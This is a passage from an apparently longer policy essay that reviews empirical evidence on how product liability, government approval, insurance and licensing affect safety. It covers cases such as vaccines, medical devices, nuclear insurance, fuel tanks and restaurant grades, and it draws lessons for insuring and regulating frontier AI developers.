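Philipson and colleagues studied prices and safety separately. For prices, they compared DTP with DT, a vaccine without the pertussis component that had prompted the lawsuits. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT cost 74 cents. By 1986 DTP cost $14.58 more than DT in 2008 dollars, a gap that Philipson and colleagues, following earlier work by the economist Richard Manning, attribute to liability. After the programme began, the price of DTP before tax fell by 34 per cent, while the price of DT rose slightly. The researchers report similar results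 with the tax included. Measles and mumps vaccines, which had also carried a high risk of lawsuits, became cheaper too.

This is good evidence that liability made vaccines more expensive, but the evidence on safety is much weaker. The study compared five childhood vaccines introduced before the programme with eight introduced after it. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reported adverse events per 100,000 doses, and the newer ones averaged 9.3. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study concluded only that the programme had not led to more dangerous vaccines.

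The comparison only weakly supports even that conclusion. The vaccines protect against different diseases, and better technology may have made the newer ones safer regardless of the law. Anyone can report an adverse event, and the reporting system doesn't check whether the vaccine caused it. The reported rates can be misleading. DTaP is safer than DTP, which it replaced, yet its reported rate was nearly twice as high, at 8.43 events per 100,000 against 4.35. The paper estimated doses from the number of children of the right age, and it appears to have kept counting children for DTP long after the switch to DTaP, which would make DTP look safer than it was.

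Manufacturers may also have been less protected than the study assumes. The Supreme Court settled only in 2011, in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth, that the 1986 law barred lawsuits over a vaccine's design. The safety data cover 1990 to 2006, when manufacturers could still worry about being sued for choosing a more dangerous design.

Philipson and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect no loss of safety. If the FDA requires more care than fear of lawsuits would produce, removing liability lowers the price without changing the level of care. This was the case in the worked example when the standard was 20 and liability alone would have produced care of 13.1. As evidence that FDA standards are this demanding, they point out that companies seldom run more clinical trials than the agency requires. That supports the claim about testing before approval, but is weaker evidence of whether companies investigate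 warning signs afterwards. They acknowledge that liability may make up for poor FDA enforcement, in which case removing it could reduce safety.

People injured by vaccines may have been better off under the programme. The average award was about $1 million in 2008 dollars, compared with about $420,000 a claim in the early 1980s, though the injuries may not have been comparable. The programme also seems to have spent far less on lawyers for each dollar that reached a patient.

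### Drug companies and the doctors who prescribe

A patient harmed by a drug can often sue both the company that made it and the doctor who prescribed it. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) studies what happens when a state makes the company easier to punish. A drug company sells to the whole country, so one state's law gives it little reason to change its product, though one might expect riskier drugs to become more expensive or less common. The state's doctors have more reason to change their behavior, because they may now pay a smaller share of any damages.

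The study measured companies' liability by whether a state capped punitive damages. Doctors rarely have to pay these damages, but a patient who hopes to win them from a drug company may go easier on the doctor in return for helpful testimony. So without a cap, the company faces more liability and the doctor may face less.

States where drug companies faced more liability had 2.3 per cent more prescriptions per visit to a doctor, but the direction differed with state limits on doctors' own liability. Some states cap the damages that doctors pay for patients' pain and suffering, which leaves doctors with little liability to shift. More liability for companies was associated with 5.2 per cent fewer prescriptions in states with such a cap and 7.4 per cent more in states without one. The paper reports a similar pattern after allowing for other differences between states.

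The contrast is hard to explain unless liability moved between companies and doctors, though states with different caps may also differ in ways the study couldn't measure. The study counted prescriptions, not injuries. Extra prescriptions could harm patients who didn't need the drug or help patients who did, so the results don't show which arrangement is safer. They do show that a law aimed at one party can change how careful another is.

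The same reasoning explains why Michigan is a poor place to test what immunity does to drug safety. From 1996 to 2024 the state gave immunity to companies that sold FDA-approved drugs, but it has only about 3 per cent of the country's population. If the immunity made companies slightly less careful, patients in Ohio would have been affected too, because they took the same pills, so comparing injuries in the two states would miss the effect. Doctors might have prescribed differently in Michigan, but there appears to be no convincing estimate of how the immunity affected patients' health.

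### Medical devices after Riegel

The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in Riegel looks like a better experiment, because it applied nationwide and protected only fully approved devices. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, compared FDA approvals in high-risk and low-risk product categories. Approvals rose in the high-risk categories relative to the low-risk ones, and manufacturers of high-risk devices had the most to gain from immunity. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which fits the idea that some liability had moved to them.

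More approvals of high-risk devices don't necessarily mean more injuries. Companies may have released unsafe devices that they would otherwise have held back for fear of lawsuits, or useful ones that the same fear had kept off the market. No study appears to have shown convincingly whether Riegel increased injuries or recalls.

Even if a study counted injuries, the counts would be hard to interpret. Horvath, in *Medical Device Dangers*, argues that lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to produce and disclose information about risks. If so, immunity could reduce reported problems even as actual problems increase.

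Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied what device companies did after people sued them, rather than after their liability was reduced. According to a Cato Institute summary (2024), products the companies introduced after the lawsuits had fewer and less severe reported adverse events than their earlier products. The companies also seemed to devote more of their research to safety. But people tend to sue over a company's worst products, so its later ones might have looked better even without a lawsuit. The evidence on research is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the companies deliberately changed what they worked on.

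### When devices no longer needed clearance

The economist Parker Rogers comes closest to testing whether official permission itself can make products less safe by blocking lawsuits. In the 1990s, the FDA stopped requiring clearance (its check for equivalence to an older device) for some low-risk products such as ventilator tubing, so manufacturers only had to register with the agency.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared these devices with similar ones whose rules had not changed. Reported adverse events fell under the lighter regulation. Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits, saying that clearance generally protected manufacturers from liability at the time, so companies that no longer needed it also lost that protection and had to take more care.

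Two further results support his explanation. Safety improved most at large companies, which can't escape a big damages award through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. When the FDA later deregulated another group of devices, whose manufacturers already lacked this protection, safety didn't noticeably change. If another effect of deregulation, such as more competition, had caused the improvement, the later group should have become safer too.

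The legal history makes this interpretation less certain. In 1996 the Supreme Court decided Lohr, which let patients sue over cleared devices. After that, manufacturers that still needed clearance should have feared lawsuits about as much as those that no longer did. It is therefore unclear how much legal protection manufacturers lost when the FDA deregulated devices around that time or later. Some difference in liability may have remained because courts were slow to follow Lohr or companies were slow to react, but it was probably smaller than a simple comparison of the two groups suggests.

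Rogers also studied devices that moved from full approval to clearance, including soft contact lenses. Reported adverse events rose for some of them, but the increase was not statistically significant. The improvement was therefore limited to devices that the FDA already considered low-risk. Lawsuits may work unusually well for such devices, because a company that makes tubing knows what can go wrong and can expect to pay for it.

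### Prices, supply and innovation

Liability can reduce safety by keeping useful products off the market. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90 per cent fall in sales of new small aircraft to them. Pilots kept flying old aircraft, and some bought home-built ones, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. A recession and high interest rates in the early 1980s also hurt sales, so liability may not explain the whole fall. But Cessna, which had stopped making small aircraft, started again soon after the 1994 act limited manufacturers' liability.

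Suppliers' fear of lawsuits can also hold back innovation by their customers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* finds that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after a sudden rise in liability risk for the companies that sold polymers for them. The rise had no significant effect on the suppliers' own polymer patents.

Rogers also found that when the FDA stopped requiring clearance for a device, patent filings rose by about 40 per cent and the prices of procedures that used it fell by a quarter. Clearance had cost manufacturers $24 million on average, and their new exposure to lawsuits evidently didn't outweigh the saving. In Galasso and Luo's study, by contrast, litigation substantially slowed the introduction of new products while it lasted. A lawsuit can therefore delay a company's later products as well as make them safer.

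A cheaper product can also improve health if more people use it. Philipson and colleagues estimate that the fall in the price of DTP raised the vaccine's benefit to buyers and manufacturers by 11 per cent. To calculate this, they used research on drugs losing their patents to estimate how much more vaccine people buy when it gets cheaper. All fifty states require pertussis vaccination for school, so demand for DTP probably responded much less to the price. The price fall is well documented, but there is less reason to think it led many more children to get vaccinated.

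### Did approval cause the loss of liability?

Most of these studies show what happens when liability changes, but they don't show that government approval changes it. The Federal Aviation Administration certified small aircraft both before and after 1994, when Congress took away the right to sue over older ones. People could still sue over certified aircraft under 18 years old. Vaccine manufacturers also needed federal permission throughout, and Congress protected them from liability after lawsuits threatened the vaccine supply. FDA approval may have made legislators more comfortable with granting immunity, but approval didn't create that immunity.

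| Setting | How liability changed | What happened to safety | Did approval cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older small aircraft | Manufacturers largely immune | Fewer accidents, mostly minor ones | No |
| Childhood vaccines | A fund largely replaced lawsuits | No clear change, but poor data | No |
| Prescription drugs | State caps shifted it between companies and doctors | Not measured | No |
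| Fully approved devices | Manufacturers largely immune after Riegel | No convincing estimate | Yes, under a 1976 statute |
| Low-risk devices freed from clearance | Manufacturers more exposed | Fewer reported adverse events | Probably in part |

The two device cases are the most relevant to whether approval crowds out liability, because official permission itself protected, or may have protected, manufacturers from lawsuits. However, one has no good measure of injuries, and the other concerns products such as tubing. The claim that this protection makes companies less careful therefore has some empirical support, but not much.

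### Pilots, patients and bystanders

Like an aircraft owner, a business that builds on a frontier model can take its own precautions. It can test the model on its own tasks, limit what the model may do and keep a person in charge of risky decisions, and it would have more reason to do so if it couldn't sue the developer. But developers' standard contracts already cap what a business customer can recover, often at a year's fees. Immunity for developers would reduce that amount only a little further, so it would probably produce much less extra care than the 1994 act did among pilots.

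A hospital that suffers a cyberattack planned with someone else's model is in a different position from a pilot. It may never have bought the model, and it can't inspect the model's safeguards. It can patch its own software, but it already has strong reasons to do that. Taking away its right to sue would mainly reduce the developer's reason to prevent the attack. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that consumers in other markets would respond as pilots did, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots get a lot of safety information.

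AI developers also differ from the aircraft manufacturers in the study because they keep control of their products. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model months after release. Immunity came too late to affect how the manufacturers designed their aircraft, but an AI developer would receive it while still making these decisions every day.

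The vaccine case would be a better precedent for AI if officials tested models as thoroughly as the FDA tests vaccines, and if injured people had a fund to claim from. Clinical trials for a new medicine typically end with tests on more than 1,000 patients. The American review of AI models in 2026 concentrated on cyber capability and left many other risks to the developer, and no such fund existed.

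A compensation fund for AI injuries would be harder to design than the one for vaccines. Congress could base the vaccine tax on years of lawsuits over known injuries, and the programme could list the injuries to expect from each vaccine. Nobody has comparable records for AI-enabled attacks. The vaccine programme compensated 2,355 people in its first twenty years, and a single AI-enabled attack could produce more claims than that in a week. Without a fund, immunity would leave victims to bear the loss themselves or rely on their own insurance.

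The research on doctors suggests that immunity for developers might make hospitals more cautious about using AI. If an approved medical model gave a patient dangerous advice and the patient couldn't sue the developer, the patient's lawyers would have more reason to pursue the hospital. Hospitals might then use such models less or check them more carefully. This could replace some of the lost pressure on developers, because cautious hospitals would prefer safer models. It would work only if hospitals could tell which models were safer, and it wouldn't help people harmed by criminals using a model, because criminals can rarely pay damages.

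## How insurers reduce risk in licensed industries

Scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" for insurers reducing harm by pricing risk, inspecting clients and setting conditions for cover. American nuclear power has both private insurance and some of the strictest government licensing of any industry, so it's a useful case for studying whether licensing crowds out insurers' efforts to reduce risk.

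### What an insurer can do about risk

Insurance on its own tends to make clients less careful. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost its neighbours $100 million, and a better valve would halve that chance for $200,000 a year. If the plant has no insurance and would have to pay for all the harm, the valve saves it $500,000 a year on average, so it buys the valve. If it has full insurance at a fixed premium, the insurer gets that saving, so the plant has no financial reason to buy the valve.

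The insurer can restore the incentive by taking $500,000 off the premium of any plant that has the valve. It can also refuse to cover plants without one, or refuse to pay a plant that falsely claimed to have one. A deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays itself, does less to prevent rare disasters. Even with a $10 million deductible, the valve would save the plant only $50,000 a year. The stronger measures work only if the insurer knows whether a plant has a working valve, which is why insurers send inspectors.

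Insurers sometimes fund safety research too. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes and develops safer technology. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a few large insurers can agree to share the cost more easily than millions of drivers can, and that insurers benefit from a safer design whichever manufacturer sells it. The paper adds that insurers seldom cooperate like this.

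In the valve example, the insurer only restores the care that companies stopped taking once they were insured. Trout argues that insurance can make companies more careful than they would be without it only if something else was already making them careless. They may be unable to pay for the harm they could cause, expect a government rescue, or neglect safety to stay ahead of competitors. Insurers can help when they don't share the problem. For example, they don't care which of their clients wins the most customers.

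Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers can stop buying a dangerous product, but people who live near a refinery can't put the same pressure on its owner. Managers also tend to dismiss disasters they have never experienced, while insurers have to plan for them. European insurers, for instance, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

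Whether insurers reduce harm depends on the client, the kind of risk, the type of insurer and the competition among insurers. For example, an insurer that fears losing a client to a rival may skip inspecting that client.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build reactors without knowing how much an accident could cost them. The law encouraged investment by capping what each plant operator could owe the public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The commission also licenses the plants.

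The first layer of cover for nuclear plants is private insurance, which a pool of insurers sells for each plant site. The required amount rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page, the policy pays for injuries, property damage and some environmental clean-up, and the $500 million is a lifetime limit, not an annual one.

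If an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, whichever reactor had the accident. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), they owe at most about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion across 95 reactors. The first layer brings the total to about $15.5 billion. The NRC and the American Nuclear Society give totals of just over $16 billion, probably because they include a 5 per cent surcharge for legal costs. Operators pay their share in annual instalments, and only after an accident.

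Suppose an accident at one reactor costs the public $10 billion. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and the operators of the 95 reactors split the rest at $100 million per reactor. If the operator that caused the accident owns only that reactor, it pays 1 per cent of the total, the same as a careful operator with one reactor elsewhere.

The two layers' combined total is also the cap on operators' liability. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the NRC protects operators against damages above the cap, and state and local governments would have to ask Congress for more relief. The government used to cover another layer of damages below the cap. Trout reports that it phased this out in favour of the industry's shared pool because it worried that the prospect of public money made operators less careful.

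### The industry's own inspectors

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, even though it had a federal licence and private liability insurance. The evidence Trout cites suggests that the insurers' pool made a real effort to monitor its clients. Nobody can know how many accidents licensing and insurers had prevented elsewhere.

The Three Mile Island accident damaged the reputation of every nuclear operator, including the careful ones, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police each other. INPO inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. The operators also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, which mainly covers damage to their own plants. An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections help determine the premium, so a careless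 operator pays more even if it never has an accident.

Trout thinks it matters that NEIL is a mutual, because operators that share each other's losses want each other to be careful. The Price-Anderson pool had given them a shared stake since 1975, but they formed no effective body to police each other until after Three Mile Island. He infers from this that regular premiums affect behaviour more than a bill that arrives only after a disaster. The inference is plausible, but the operators had also just seen a meltdown and the public's reaction to it, so premiums may explain little of the change.

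The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies mostly on peer pressure, backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) power to revoke licences. In one case INPO gave the NRC damaging information about a plant owner, whose chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs. Without a regulator behind it, INPO would have had much less influence over that company.

Nuclear plant operators had become more willing to correct each other in private, but their solidarity also helped end a lawsuit that was informing the public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information emerged about the owner's practices and the manufacturer's quality control. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

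### Licence, cap or backstop?

Some evidence suggests that licensing made the nuclear industry complacent. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that people in the industry had come to equate meeting the regulations with safety. This is close to the claim that approval leads a company to reduce its own safety efforts. But licensing did not stop people from suing, as the Silkwood case showed, and federal rules required operators to buy the insurance that brought in private inspectors. INPO, the industry's own safety body, also drew some of its strength from the NRC's power over licences.

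The cap and the shared pool reduced operators' financial incentives to prevent accidents more directly. An operator with one reactor pays about $158 million towards the public's losses whether an accident costs $16 billion or $100 billion. It still has a strong reason to avoid a meltdown, even if NEIL covered part of the loss, because a meltdown would destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars. A cap would be more dangerous for AI, because a developer whose model helped someone attack a hospital would lose no comparable property of its own.

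The cap is also a subsidy, because operators don't have to buy insurance for harm above it. In principle, the subsidy is worth the expected harm above the cap, but any estimate depends on the chance of a very rare accident. Suppose the worst accident would cost $100 billion, which is $84 billion more than a $16 billion cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy is worth $840,000 per reactor per year, or about $80 million for the whole industry. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the industry's subsidy is about $800 million a year.

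Serious accidents have been too rare to show which estimate of their probability is more accurate. It is also debatable how much of the subsidy benefits operators. Most would go bankrupt long before paying $100 billion, so the public would bear much of the loss even without a liability cap. A large subsidy therefore would not prove that the cap had greatly weakened deterrence.

The public backstop is harder to judge. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting a rescue "charity hazard", and criticises Price-Anderson for charging operators roughly flat rates for federal protection, regardless of their safety. But insurers and operators had made clear they would not go ahead without a backstop, and operators accepted compulsory private insurance in return. The backstop may therefore have increased private scrutiny.

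No study appears to have separated the effects of the licence, the cap and the backstop, which all applied to the whole industry at once. Underground fuel tanks provide a better test of the backstop, because several states had the same federal safety rules but paid for leaks differently.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana

A leaking petrol tank can contaminate drinking water, and the cleanup can cost more than a small petrol station will ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can reduce this risk even when other policies don't. Small firms escape fines by going bankrupt, and they ignore safety mandates because regulators can't afford to monitor them all.

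Federal rules issued in 1988 set technical standards for tanks and required owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Owners could buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged a small annual fee, typically $100 a tank, and got most of their money from a fuel tax. The fee was the same for a new double-walled tank as for an old steel one that was likely to rust.

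By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

Private insurers charged more for riskier fuel tanks. In 1997, three insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year for a new system of three fibreglass tanks. For a 1975 system with bare steel tanks, two of them quoted $3,800 and $5,610, and the third refused to cover it. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) calculated in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, while doing the work early would cost it about $2,700. Owners who belonged to a state fund had no such incentive to replace tanks early.

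The study compared reported leaks before and after the change in Michigan, leaving out 1995 itself.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere as owners replaced old tanks to meet the federal standards, but most in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks there over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. But Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have been 3.5 instead of 2.56. By that comparison, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large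 effect.

Michigan improved more than Illinois, and about half of the difference came from stations that stayed open throughout the period. They closed more of their tanks, especially old ones, than stations in the other states did. The other half came from stations that closed. The stations Michigan lost had been more likely to leak, although it did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

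Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and inspectors tested the site whenever an owner removed a tank. A more serious limitation is that only one state changed its policy, so something else specific to Michigan could have contributed to the result. Yin and colleagues recommend repeating the study in the nine other states that later closed their funds.

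The federal safety standards applied in all three states, so they can't explain why Michigan did better. The important difference was who paid for leaks. Public money even seems to have weakened the standards. An Environmental Protection Agency official told the researchers he had heard that fund administrators often paid for clean-ups even when the tank owner had broken the rules, because legislators treated payment as an entitlement and the pollution had to be cleaned up anyway. Private insurers often refused to cover tanks that fell short of the new standards, even before older tanks had to meet them. When the final deadline passed at the end of 1998, many stations in Illinois closed at once. Michigan had no such rush, because most of its old stations had already closed or upgraded.

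The tank example suggests that a safety standard for AI need not crowd out insurers, but a promise to pay for accidents at a flat price might. Insurers could achieve a lot with tanks because they knew what made one leak and could easily check its age and material. It's much harder for them to tell whether a frontier model is safe.

### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, proposes that Congress require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. He doesn't think developers' inability to pay is the main problem. He estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover in total, which is small compared with the resources of the largest developers. He doesn't expect Sam Altman or Elon Musk to behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

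AI developers believe that the stakes are enormous as they compete to build the most advanced AI, so they put money into capability that they might otherwise spend on preventing rare disasters. Safety research is expensive, and its results often help competitors. One developer's disaster could also ruin the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each developer saves money if it leaves the precautions to others. An insurer that covered all the large developers would gain from research that made any of them safer.

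The insurance requirement would apply only to catastrophes, not to the routine failures that existing insurers are starting to cover. Its coverage limits would be high, so that the insurer had a lot to lose. It would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned entirely by the company they cover, because a developer that insured itself through its own subsidiary would still bear its own losses, and no outsider would have a reason to inspect it.

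Trout wants the requirement to lead to a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, preferably a mutual like NEIL. Six developers could match the $15 billion that nuclear operators pledge to each other if each pledged $2.5 billion. Cooperation would be harder for AI developers, though, because they compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear operators were local monopolies when they founded INPO. As owners of the insurer, AI developers might also agree to be lenient with each other or write rules that kept newcomers out. Trout recognises that competitors may struggle to trust each other and that antitrust law could be an obstacle. He suggests that a government mandate could protect developers from antitrust claims over safety practices.

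### Can insurers price the risk?

The main objection is that nobody knows enough about catastrophic AI risk to price it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, base this objection on the record of cyber insurance. Most companies did not have to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. They also relied on questionnaires, partly because clients disliked closer inspection, and set premiums mostly by a client's revenue or industry.

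Trout replies that insurers have survived in other uncertain markets by charging more when they know less, with examples from nuclear power, terrorism and pandemics. He also points out that a premium can encourage care even if the total is wrong. Suppose a developer's true expected losses are $10 million a year and a cautious insurer charges $30 million. If a safeguard would prevent $5 million of those losses and the insurer offers a $5 million discount for adopting it, the developer still has the right incentive.

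Trout's single insurer would also avoid some problems of cyber insurance, because it would have only a few clients to study and they couldn't leave for a competitor that asked fewer questions.

But the insurer would still have to know which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on that beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. A discount for a useless safeguard would waste money and might make everyone feel safer than they were. Trout's answer is strongest for precautions that an insurer can test, such as protecting a model from theft. It is weaker for dangers such as loss of control over a future system, where an insurer or a government reviewer would know little more than the developer.

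### When private regulation weakens public regulation

Trout also considers the objection that regulation by insurers could crowd out public regulation, the reverse of the usual crowding-out claim. If a respected private insurer inspected every frontier developer, Congress might see less need to pay for public inspectors. The government would then have fewer people who could tell whether the insurer was doing its job.

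Cyber insurance may have delayed compulsory reporting of cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that such reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that the private sector, led by insurers, would collect the data. Insurers didn't collect it, so everyone knew less about which defences worked.

This problem could also affect a private regulator. INPO's pressure on plant owners depended partly on the NRC's ability to understand its warnings and act on them. The government's AI testing office was much weaker than the NRC in late 2026, so an insurer that reported a reckless developer could not count on a comparable response. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the office alongside any insurance requirement and giving it access to the insurer's inspection reports.

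## Whether official approval makes customers less careful

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI model to help its doctors and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is unsafe for this work. Using an unsafe model would cost the hospital $2 million, and a $50,000 test beforehand would find the problem. The test saves $200,000 on average, so the hospital pays for it. If the government has already approved the model and the hospital therefore puts the chance at only 1 per cent, the test saves just $20,000 on average and isn't worth the money.

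Skipping the test does no harm if the government's review has cut the chance to 1 per cent, because the hospital is relying on work that someone else has done. But if officials examined only whether the model can hack computers, the chance is still 10 per cent, and the hospital has accepted an expected loss of $200,000 to save $50,000. A developer with a safer model can win the business of hospitals that test, so when they stop testing, it gains less from exceeding the official standard. Smaller customers also lose, because a clinic that can't afford its own test benefits when large hospitals test the same model.

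Approval weakens customers' pressure in this way only if buyers know about it, trust it, and were checking products themselves beforehand. Official review can also strengthen that pressure. If the government publishes its findings, buyers who could never have tested the product can act on them, and a developer gains more from being safer.

### Licensed plumbers and painters

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied an American website where people hire plumbers, electricians, painters and other tradespeople. A customer describes a job and receives quotes, each with the tradesperson's average rating and number of reviews, and sometimes a badge confirming an occupational licence.

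The researchers compared each tradesperson's bids just before and just after the licence badge appeared. They could do this because the website typically took about six days to verify an uploaded licence, and the exact time was close to random. Simply comparing tradespeople who upload a licence with those who don't would mislead, because the two groups probably differ in other ways.

The badge made no detectable difference to the chance of being hired, although the data could not rule out an effect of about 1 percentage point. A first review raised the chance by 2.8 percentage points, a large increase given that only 7 per cent of bids led to a recorded hire. Taken at face value, an estimate from a separate analysis implies that customers valued the badge about as much as a price cut from $200 to $197. The researchers also surveyed more than 5,000 people who had recently hired someone for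 home improvements. About half mentioned price among their top three reasons for choosing a person, and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned licensing.

Official approval could make customers complacent even if they ignore the badge. Farronato and colleagues suggest that customers may trust the rules to guarantee acceptable work. More than a third of the people surveyed didn't know whether the law required a licence for their job, and more than half supported licensing rules. Someone who assumes that every tradesperson on the website is competent has no reason to look for a badge, and may be less careful in other ways. The test of the badge can't detect this, because licensing laws applied both before and after the badge appeared. To find out whether licensing makes people less careful, researchers would have to compare customers who live under such laws with similar customers who don't.

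Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, as the crowding-out claim requires, but the evidence is thin. Their online appendix shows no clear effect of the licence badge even for tradespeople with no previous hires through the website, who should have had the most to gain from it.

The researchers also compared states with stricter and looser rules. A plumber in Rhode Island needed five years' experience, two exams and $737 in fees, while a painting contractor in Massachusetts only had to pay $250. Compared with average rules, rules as strict as Rhode Island's for plumbers were associated with 2 per cent fewer quotes and prices 3 to 4 per cent higher. Customers were no more likely to give five stars or to use the website again under stricter rules. They also did not request more work in the strictly licensed trades,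 as they might have done if the rules had reassured them.

That is a reason to doubt the value of strict licensing for painters, but customer ratings are a poor measure of safety. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that customers may not notice dangers that appear years later or harm other people, and that the study's data may miss very rare but serious mistakes. Many of the worst risks from frontier models are also rare or fall on people other than the customer, so satisfied customers would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

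### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a grade. A restaurant got an A for a score of at least 90 per cent, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Below 70, the card showed only the score. Displaying the card was mandatory in places that had adopted the new rule and voluntary elsewhere.

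*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) analysed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Customers may have assumed that any restaurant the county allowed to stay open was clean enough, or they may just have had no way of knowing each restaurant's score.

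Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for the average restaurant. It rose by 0.7 per cent at those with a B and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by 5.3 per cent where display was compulsory, after allowing for changes in how inspectors calculated them, and by 3.9 per cent where it was voluntary, although owners there may have expected it to become compulsory.

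Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that restaurants already had some reason to stay clean before hygiene grade cards appeared. Chain membership was one reason, and the strength of reputational pressure depended on how many customers came back. Hygiene still improved significantly after the cards appeared, so the published results seem to have added to the pressure from customers instead of replacing it.

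Where buyers see the results also matters. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review website Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent, compared with higher-scoring ones. A warning on the pages of restaurants with serious violations reduced it by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received a warning also became less likely to receive a second one.

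Jin and Leslie's most influential finding was that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent, but this result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When the researchers applied Jin and Leslie's method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

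The original analysis also assumed that outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-borne illness followed the same trend as admissions for other digestive disorders, when the two moved in opposite directions. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California, the effect disappeared.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of the south. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, since restaurant chains and suppliers operate across county lines, but it can't explain a decline that began years before the cards. The outbreak explains most of the fall more convincingly.

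Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but their criticism makes the higher scores harder to interpret. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to show that scores rose because kitchens became cleaner, and not just because inspectors became more generous. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A grew from 58 per cent when the programme began to 83 per cent by 2003, which could reflect either change. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found flaws in the design and practice of restaurant grading. The evidence that customers respond to published grades is therefore better than the evidence that the grades made food safer.

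### What AI customers check

Large organisations usually put a frontier model through a security review before buying access to it. They send the developer a questionnaire and ask for an outside auditor's report on how the company protects data, commonly a SOC 2 report, which follows a standard set by American accountants. They also negotiate over who may see their data and whether the developer may train on it. Some look for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages AI. Careful buyers then try the model on their own tasks.

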